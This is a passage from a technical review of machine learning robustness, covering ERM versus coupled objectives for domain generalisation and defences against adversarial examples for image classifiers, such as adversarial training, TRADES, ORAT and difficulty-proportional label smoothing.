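Later work has strengthened the ERM baseline. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) improved how ERM is trained without changing its principle. Each addition raised accuracy, in some cases by more than two points. Zhu and colleagues quote the claim by Teterwak and colleagues that ERM++ beats all recent methods on DomainBed.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, tried eleven combinations of settings per method and data set, and tuned on the training environments. The table gives average accuracy for ERM and four of the eight specialised methods. The action tests use video and sound. The last row is for networks trained on data from the test environment.

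| Method | Kitchen actions | Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| SimMMDG | 63.4% | 70.8% | 73.8% | 64.7% |
| JAT | 63.0% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 66.1% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| Trained on the test environment | 71.1% | 92.8% | 99.9% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. This is fair for sentiment, but not for motor faults, where MOOSA beat ERM by 8.3 points. Their claim that no method wins everywhere is better supported. MBCD was best on kitchen actions but fell below ERM on motor faults and sentiment.

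Two methods in the table clearly couple training examples. SimMMDG uses a supervised contrastive loss, and JAT trains the representation so that another network cannot predict which environment an example came from. With video, sound and optical flow together, SimMMDG reached 68.1% on kitchen actions, the best result of any method and 5.1 points above ERM. This is among the more encouraging recent results for a coupled loss, but SimMMDG also splits the representation into shared and separate parts and learns to translate between types of input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coupling. MOOSA, which did better on motor faults, relies on auxiliary tasks such as reconstructing one type of input from another.

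### Telling ERM where an input comes from

In the tests described earlier, Zhu and colleagues gave ERM models information about the environment as an extra input. This information helps when the correct label for the same input differs between environments. It can also help when a single classifier is correct in every environment but the model is too simple to represent it.

Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 1 in photographs, which show a dog when it exceeds 0.5, and from 2 to 3 in sketches, which show a dog when it exceeds 2.5. A flexible model can learn both ranges from the feature alone, but a model with a single threshold will misclassify at least 25% of images if both styles are equally common and their feature values are evenly spread. If the single-threshold model is also told the style, it can subtract 2 from the feature for sketches and classify every image correctly with a threshold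 of 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues predicted that this second benefit would disappear as models became more flexible. They tested this on PACS by fitting linear classifiers to the frozen features of large pretrained image models. The table gives accuracy with and without a short description of the image's style, such as "a pencil sketch".

| Pretrained model | Small, image only | Small, with style | Large, image only | Large, with style |
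|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.2% |

The style description helped large models less than small ones in all three families. With images alone, moving from a small model to a large one improved accuracy by 3.6 to 8.5 points, much more than the description did. Where people label the same sentence differently, extra information can help a model of any size, because even a flexible model cannot work out from the sentence alone whose opinion it should predict. Zhu and colleagues also found a gain for the reviewers whose ratings were hardest to predict. In the Amazon data, adding other reviews by the same person raised tenth-percentile accuracy from 55.1% to 56.4%, with a spread of 0.8 points between runs.

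### Large pretrained models

Research on distribution shift has moved towards adapting large pretrained models. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews more than 40 methods for labelling every pixel of an image, mostly for automated driving. Older methods are designed to learn features from simulated images that also work on real ones. Newer methods start from a model pretrained on huge collections of web images and are designed to preserve what it has already learned.

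Dong and colleagues found that pretraining can make a much larger difference than any special objective, but only for some shifts. On actions by humans, animals and cartoons, the largest CLIP model they tested reached 91.1% without training on any of the data, compared with 71.0% for the best method trained on the other environments. But on kitchen actions, the best pretrained model reached only 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for ERM. These models also cannot process some of the inputs in the other tests, such as vibration signals from a motor.

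CLIP learned from images and captions with a contrastive loss, which is a coupled objective, but it also saw far more data than the networks it was compared with. Its success is therefore not good evidence for either ERM or coupling. Web images include plenty of animals and cartoons, so an environment that is new to a small network may be familiar to CLIP. Schwonberg and Gottschalk raise a similar objection to methods that use real photographs in tests of transfer from simulated images to real ones. They accept that the approach is practical, but argue that it avoids the original problem and makes comparisons less fair.

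There is less evidence about large language models. The text experiments by Koh and colleagues and by Idrissi and colleagues used fine-tuned DistilBERT and BERT models, which are very small by current standards. We cannot tell from these experiments whether group DRO would still help on a task like MultiNLI when fine-tuning a current model that already handles negation well.

### Are these the wrong tests for invariance?

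Defenders of invariance methods can reply that most benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in the first version of their paper (2020) that the environments in every DomainBed data set except the coloured digits probably change the images but not how images relate to labels. IRM has little to add in that case, as explained earlier. Galstyan (2022) likewise notes in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that most specialised methods beat ERM on toy problems such as the coloured digits, unlike in DomainBed.

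This is a good reason not to treat a tie on PACS as evidence about spurious features. It is less persuasive for Waterbirds, CelebA and the toxic comments, where the spurious feature's relation to the label differs between groups. Group DRO helped on those data sets, but balancing did about as well. For product reviews, the relation between text and rating changes from one reviewer to the next, but there may be no invariant predictor that works for every reviewer. Invariance methods need a case between these extremes, in which some features change their relation to the label, others keep it, and simple balancing cannot separate the two.

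IRM did worse than ERM even on three WILDS data sets with many environments: 323 cameras, 8,421 code repositories and 120,084 molecular structures. This weakens another defence of IRM, that the benchmarks have too few environments. The theory of IRM can require more environments than there are spurious dimensions, and PACS has only four. But more environments can also mean less data in each. The molecule data set averages fewer than four examples per structure, so any quantity estimated separately for each structure is very noisy. These results therefore do not rule out a method that could use many environments efficiently, but adding environments was not enough to make the practical version of IRM work.

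ERM also seems to fall short of the best performance possible on these tests. Models trained on data from the test environments did much better on satellite images, motor faults and cartoons, so a better method had room to improve on ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that their negative result applies only to the settings they tested, and that every method for new environments relies on an assumption nobody can check in advance. Someone who expects a particular kind of shift may therefore still have a reason to choose a coupled objective. To test that choice, they would need validation data with a similar shift and a balanced ERM baseline tuned on the same data.

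## Do coupled objectives protect against adversarial examples?

An attacker chooses inputs to exploit a particular model's weaknesses, which nobody did in the tests of distribution shift. Ordinary networks perform very badly on such inputs. In *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a small convolutional network classified 92.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 6.8% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a 0-to-255 scale.

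ERM with an ordinary loss does not account for adversarial changes to the input, but engineers can instead minimise the average loss on adversarial examples. A coupled objective would therefore have to offer something that this average cannot.

### Is ERM to blame?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely on features that predict the label but can be reversed by a small change to the input. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature g is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input.

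Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, one feature equals 2y plus noise of variance 1, and 400 others each equal 0.2y plus independent noise of variance 1. The average of the 400 weak features predicts the label correctly 99.997% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the strong feature, so ERM relies mainly on the weak ones. If an attacker can shift every feature by 0.3, the accuracy of the weak features' average falls to 2.3%, while that of the strong feature falls only to 95.5%.

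The main evidence in Ilyas et al.'s "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is a relabelling experiment. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then labelled it with the wrong class. For example, an image that people would still recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images classified unaltered test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained features that help to identify the new classes in ordinary images. In a second experiment, they removed most of the fragile features from the training images, and ordinary training then produced a fairly robust network. This suggests that the vulnerability comes from features that are present in the data and help to reduce the loss, rather than from averaging the loss over examples.

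Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave a different explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, each equal to the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier that uses a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights is right on more than 99.9% of new inputs, but wrong on nearly all of them if an attacker can shift each coordinate by 0.5. Averaging ten training examples raises the accuracy under attack to about 99.6%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in a model of this kind, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the number of dimensions, even when a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The result holds for every learning algorithm, so changing the objective cannot remove the need for more examples in that model.

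*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows that a model can fit n labels with roughly n weights but needs far more to fit them smoothly. Under some conditions on the inputs and the size of the weights, a model that fits noisy labels with error below the noise level has a steepest slope of at least about √(nd/p), where d is the number of input dimensions and p the number of weights. Ignoring constants, a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000, d = 3,072) needs about 154 million weights. A network with 1.65 million weights, like the small Inception network that fitted random labels, must be about ten times as steep somewhere as a smooth fit.

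If the first explanation is right, a new objective could help by penalising fragile features, but so could a per-example loss. A new objective cannot supply missing data or weights, but it could stop the network from fitting noisy labels, in which case Bubeck and Sellke's lower limit no longer applies. Deciding which labels to leave unfitted may require comparing examples, which is probably the best argument for coupling here.

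### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training minimises the average attacked loss:

J = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + d), yᵢ)

Each step of adversarial training searches for a damaging change to every image in the batch, then lowers the loss on the changed images. If the search takes ten gradient steps, training needs about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a linear classifier, adversarial training gives zero weight to features that the attacker can reverse. In the example with 401 features, it would keep only the strong one. Accuracy under attack would then be 95.5%, but accuracy on unaltered inputs would fall from more than 99.99% to 97.7%.

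TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), separates these two aims:

J = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(xᵢ) ‖ p(xᵢ + d)) ]

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. Suppose there are two classes and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. The ordinary loss on x is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with β = 6 the total is about 1.46. The second term does not use the label, so it is zero whenever the attack does not change the probabilities, even if they are wrong. Like adversarial training, TRADES does not couple different original examples.

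Lee and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with each method and allowed pixel values to change by up to 8 levels. Adversarial training reached 87.2% accuracy on ordinary images and 51.8% under a strong attack, and TRADES reached 85.7% and 54.1%.

### When the attacker has a shared budget

Adversarial training gives the attacker the same limit on every example. In Wasserstein DRO, the limit applies to the data set as a whole. Leaving aside the option of splitting one example between several places, the objective is

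J = max over d₁, …, dₙ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + dᵢ), yᵢ), with (1/n) Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖² ≤ ρ

This version moves the training examples to new positions, whereas chi-squared DRO only reweights them. The shared budget couples the examples. Suppose moving two examples by a distance s raises their losses by 4s and 3s respectively. With ρ = 0.5, the squared distances can add up to at most 1, and the most damaging moves are 0.8 and 0.6. If training makes the second example's loss insensitive to movement, the attacker uses the whole budget on the first example and moves it by 1.

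As with the other forms of DRO, the coupling passes through one number. If the attacker pays a price γ for each unit of squared distance, the loss on an example becomes

max over d of [ ℓ(f(x + d), y) − γ‖d‖² ]

In the example, a penalty weight of 2.5 produces the same moves of 0.8 and 0.6. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) fixes this weight in advance, which turns the objective back into ERM with a different per-example loss. When the loss is smooth and the weight is high enough, the search for the worst move has a single maximum that gradient steps can find, which makes a guarantee possible. But a high weight also limits the guarantee to small moves.

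The shared budget is a doubtful model of an attack on a classifier. With ρ = 0.01, the attacker can move 1% of the examples by a distance of 1 and leave the rest alone. But someone who wants to fool a classifier with one particular image has no reason to change other images less in order to change that one more.

### What has raised robust accuracy?

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adversarial changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, roughly three points above the previous best. Other researchers may have passed that figure since. The improvement came from better balancing network size, the amount and quality of synthetic training images, and computation. From the trend in their results, Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that accuracy will level off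 near 90%, so more computation alone would not solve the problem.

Smaller-scale experiments by Lee and colleagues support the same conclusion. Robust self-training, a method that uses extra unlabelled images, reached 57.3% accuracy with a million generated images, 3.2 points more than TRADES without them. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training raised the accuracy of their own method from 54.0% to 55.9% without new data or a new objective.

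### Why gains disappear under stronger attacks

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the same adversarially trained network scored 61.1%, 56.4% or 51.8%, depending on the attack.

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find a damaging change. A defence can make this gradient useless without making the network's decisions more stable, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, multiplying all of a network's class scores by 100 turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 200. The probabilities of the wrong classes then round to zero, and so does the gradient. The network still makes the same decision on every image, altered or not, but an attack that relies on the gradient now fails.

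In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks designed to get around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Croce and Hein (2020) then combined several attacks into AutoAttack, a standard suite that needs no tuning for each defence. They applied it to more than 50 published models and, for all but one, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten points.

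AutoAttack makes comparisons fairer, but it does not replace an adaptive evaluation, in which the tester studies a particular defence and designs an attack for it. Lee and colleagues used adaptive auto attack (A³), which is also automatic. It adapts its starting points and concentrates on promising images, but it was not designed for their method. Results under these suites are much better evidence than results under one fixed attack, though an attack designed for the particular defence could still lower them.

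### Penalties on pairs and on hidden layers

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, observed that an attack moves an image's representation towards those of the wrong class. They added a loss on triplets of images to adversarial training:

max( 0, D(z′, z⁺) − D(z′, z⁻) + α )

Here z′ is the representation of an attacked image, z⁺ that of an ordinary image from the same class, and z⁻ that of an ordinary image from another class. D is a distance and α a margin. If an attacked dog image is at distance 0.4 from another dog image and 0.3 from a cat image, and α is 0.05, the loss is 0.15. It falls to zero once the cat image is at least 0.05 further away than the other dog image. Like the contrastive loss, it couples examples through their representations.

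Mao and colleagues reported gains of up to 4% in robust accuracy over earlier methods. This improvement is useful if it holds, but the work predates AutoAttack. Their method adds a triplet loss to adversarial training, so the results also don't show that coupling alone protects a network.

The HSIC penalties of Wang, Jian and colleagues act on every hidden layer z:

J = average cross-entropy + a · Σ HSIC(x, z) − b · Σ HSIC(y, z)

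The sums run over the layers. The first term penalises a layer's dependence on the input, and the second rewards its dependence on the label. With linear kernels and a one-dimensional layer z = wx, HSIC(x, z) is w² times the squared variance of x, so halving the slope w divides the penalty by four. A smaller slope also passes on less of an attacker's change to the input. As with the within-class penalty, however, the next layer can undo this by doubling its weights.

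Wang, Jian and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces a classifier's sensitivity under certain assumptions. They also report better robustness with and without adversarial training. The gains without adversarial training need more careful testing, because a penalty that changes the scale of the hidden layers could also weaken the gradients that attacks follow. With adversarial training, the penalty has to improve on a method that has held up well against strong attacks.

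### Should training concentrate on vulnerable examples?

Attackers can choose their targets, so it seems sensible to train harder on the examples that are easiest to attack. In *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed a version of adversarial training that learns to give more weight to attacked examples that the network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies. If the weight on one example depends on the others, the objective couples them. They reported large gains against attackers who concentrate on vulnerable examples, with little loss against attackers who do not.

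Two related methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, also reweight attacked examples. Hu and colleagues compared all three with a method of their own, called ORAT, which does roughly the opposite. It applies a ranked loss of the kind described earlier to the attacked examples, leaving out the m largest losses and averaging the next ones down to rank k:

J = (1/(k − m)) · (sum of the attacked losses ranked m + 1 to k)

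With losses of 6, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1 on the attacked examples, m = 1 and k = 3, J is 0.85, the mean of the middle two losses. ORAT leaves out the largest loss because that example may be mislabelled, and the smallest because the network has already learned that example. Like other ranked losses, ORAT couples the examples.

Hu and colleagues avoid sorting by training two thresholds, λ and λ̂, alongside the network. Once the thresholds stop changing, each example contributes min(λ̂, max(ℓ − λ, 0)), where ℓ is its loss under attack. This contribution depends only on the example's own loss, and is constant when ℓ is very low or very high. With fixed thresholds, ORAT would therefore be ERM, as CVaR is when τ is fixed.

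The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. The networks were apparently trained on noisy labels, because adversarial training with clean labels reached 73.5% on CIFAR-10 against a simpler attack with changes of up to 2 levels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2 levels | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | CIFAR-100, 2 levels | CIFAR-100, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.6% | 23.1% | 17.1% | 9.9% |
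| GAIRAT | 40.8% | 20.6% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| MAIL | 40.4% | 19.0% | 13.7% | 7.3% |
| Learned weights | 43.5% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 8.7% |
| Label correction | 45.1% | 22.3% | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| ORAT | 45.6% | 23.4% | 19.7% | 12.2% |

The learned weights scored 1.0 to 2.4 points lower than plain adversarial training, and GAIRAT and MAIL also did worse in nearly every case. Noisy labels are hard for any method that favours badly fitted examples, as these do. The results are a reason to avoid such weights on noisy data, but they do not show how the methods compare on clean data.

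ORAT's gains are modest on CIFAR-10 and larger on CIFAR-100. It also had more settings to tune than adversarial training, since Hu and colleagues searched over values of k and m. ORAT is the same as adversarial training when m = 0 and k = n, so with a good search it should rarely do much worse.

With clean labels and a simpler attack of up to 8 levels, ORAT raised accuracy from 33.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.5% to 27.2% on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues suggest that the original data sets may contain outliers too. Discarding suspicious examples before training worked less well, reaching 17.3% on CIFAR-100 with 30% of the labels randomised and changes of up to 2 levels, compared with 21.4% for ORAT. An example's loss changes during training, so it may help to keep revising which examples to ignore.

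Randomising 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels lowered the accuracy of adversarial training from 48.2% to 20.3% under changes of up to 2 levels, and ORAT recovered only 2 of the roughly 28 points lost. Label noise had a surprisingly large effect in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, 10% noise lowered the accuracy of ordinary training on unattacked images from 92.5% to 62.2%, whereas ERM still reached 77.5% with 20% noise in the experiments on tilted losses. Something in the training set-up may have made these networks unusually sensitive to noise, so ORAT's gains may not carry over to other settings.

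Hu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a model approaches the lowest possible error under attack as its expected ORAT loss approaches the minimum. One condition is that some classifier makes no errors under attack, which is unlikely for blurred or ambiguous photographs. Their bound on the generalisation gap grows as 1/ν, where ν is the fraction of examples that count towards the average, so using half of the examples instead of all of them doubles the bound.

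### A robust loss for single examples

A loss can also limit the influence of badly fitted examples without comparing them. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, derive such a loss from a family of divergences between the network's class probabilities and the label. Leaving out constants, the loss on one example is

ℓ = Σⱼ pⱼ^(1+β) − ((1 + β)/B) · p_y^B

where pⱼ is the probability of class j, p_y is that of the labelled class, and β and B are settings. The objective averages this over the examples. Each term depends on one prediction and its label, so the mixed derivatives between examples are zero and the objective is uncoupled.

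With β = 1, the loss is the squared distance between the probabilities and the label. With β = 0, it has the same minimisers as generalised cross-entropy with q = B, and therefore as tilted ERM with t = −B. If β = 0, B = 0.5 and the network gives the labelled class a probability of 1%, the gradient with respect to that class's score is a tenth of its size under cross-entropy. This smaller gradient helps with mislabelled data, as negative tilting does, but Jana and Ghosh claim that the loss also protects against adversarial attacks.

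Their test of that claim is weak. They attacked a separate small network trained on MNIST, trained new networks on the altered digits, and then tested these networks on digits altered in the same way. They did not attack the new networks themselves, so the test measures whether a network can learn a fixed kind of alteration.

Under one of the four attacks, a network trained with cross-entropy classified 99.5% of the altered test digits correctly, more than the 98.2% it reached when trained and tested on ordinary digits. The alterations seem to have made the task easier, perhaps because each one depends on the true label and so gives a clue to it. Under another attack, each method's accuracy was the same on altered and ordinary digits to four decimal places, so that attack may have changed very little.

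Even on this test, the new loss made little difference. The best of about thirty settings reached 99.6%, compared with 99.5% for cross-entropy. On ordinary digits after the same training, cross-entropy reached 65.2%. Jana and Ghosh report a best result of 65.8% for the new loss in their text, but the highest value in their table is 64.4%. These experiments therefore do not show that the loss protects a network against attack, though the results on label noise are more convincing.

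### Do hard examples make a network less robust?

Lee and colleagues measured how often a network misclassified each CIFAR-10 image during training, and defined the hard images as those it misclassified most often. When they removed the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images, accuracy under the A³ attack rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered accuracy under the attack to 49.7%.

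A calculation suggests why attacks make hard examples harder. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score has magnitude 0.27 for a hard example with a score of 1 in favour of the correct class, and 0.02 for an easy example with a score of 4. If an attacker lowers both scores by 0.8, the magnitudes rise to 0.45 and 0.04. The attack therefore adds about nine times as much to the hard example's influence on the network as to the easy one's.

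Adversarially trained networks seem to memorise the hardest training images without learning anything general from them. A network with the 5,000 hardest images in its training set eventually classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, while a network trained without them classified none correctly. When Lee and colleagues gave these images random labels, robust accuracy on the test set fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%, so the original labels had contributed almost nothing to it. The labels did help with ordinary images, on which accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

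Another test compared training on only the 10,000 hardest images with training on only the 10,000 easiest. With ordinary training, accuracy on ordinary test images was similar, at 77.6% after training on the hard images and 78.5% after training on the easy ones. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 8.7% after training on the hard images, which is worse than guessing, and 39.6% after training on the easy ones. This fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since the hard images seem to contain useful features but few robust ones.

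Lee and colleagues' theory is less convincing than these experiments. They assume that hard examples have no robust features and prove that adding more of them lowers accuracy under attack. For normal test examples, this result also depends on a constant term in the classifier, which they fix at a non-zero value. If that term is zero, adding hard examples does not affect accuracy on normal ones. Real examples also do not divide cleanly into hard and normal. Removing up to 20% of the training images helped, but removing more reduced the benefit.

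Difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS) gives hard examples less certain labels instead of deleting them, so the network no longer has to become certain about an image it can fit only by memorising it. DPLS counts the network's mistakes on each unaltered image over the first 90 passes through the data and rescales the counts to a score s between 0 and 1. The label assigns the correct class a probability of 1 − (1 − λ)s and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With λ = 0.5, an image with s = 0.6 gets 70% for its own class and 3.3% for each of the other nine.

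DPLS uses other examples only to rescale the scores. Once it has softened the labels, it trains adversarially on them with an uncoupled objective. The table gives accuracy under A³ with changes of up to 8 levels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 has ten classes of objects but only 5,000 training images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
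| Adversarial training | 51.8% | 27.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| Without the hardest tenth | 52.6% | 28.1% | 40.9% | 33.2% |
| Equal smoothing for all | 52.0% | 27.7% | 38.4% | 32.1% |
| DPLS | 54.0% | 29.3% | 42.0% | 34.8% |
| TRADES | 54.1% | 28.1% | 47.5% | 33.2% |
| TRADES with DPLS | 55.2% | 29.7% | 49.1% | 36.1% |

DPLS improved on both standard methods on all four data sets. Equal smoothing helped much less, although its average strength was similar on most data sets, so which examples get softer labels seems to matter. Reducing the weight of hard examples in proportion to their difficulty reached 53.2% on CIFAR-10, nearly as much as DPLS, but with about one point less accuracy on ordinary images. The tables give no spread between training runs, so differences of half a point are hard to judge.

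Testing with a weaker attack greatly exaggerated the benefit of DPLS on SVHN. Under a standard gradient attack, DPLS appeared to raise accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5%, a gain of almost 24 points, but under the stronger A³ attack the gain was 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the first result resembles gradient masking but argue that the remaining gain is real. This is plausible because A³ combines several safeguards against masking. On CIFAR-10, they also tried an attack that uses only the network's decisions and no gradients, and DPLS remained about one point ahead.

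The gains also shrink as the baseline improves. On CIFAR-10, DPLS added 2.2 points to plain adversarial training and 1.1 to TRADES. It added only about half a point to a method that also perturbs the network's weights, and the same to robust self-training with a million generated images. If this pattern holds, softer labels would add little to the strongest current models, which already train on large amounts of synthetic data.
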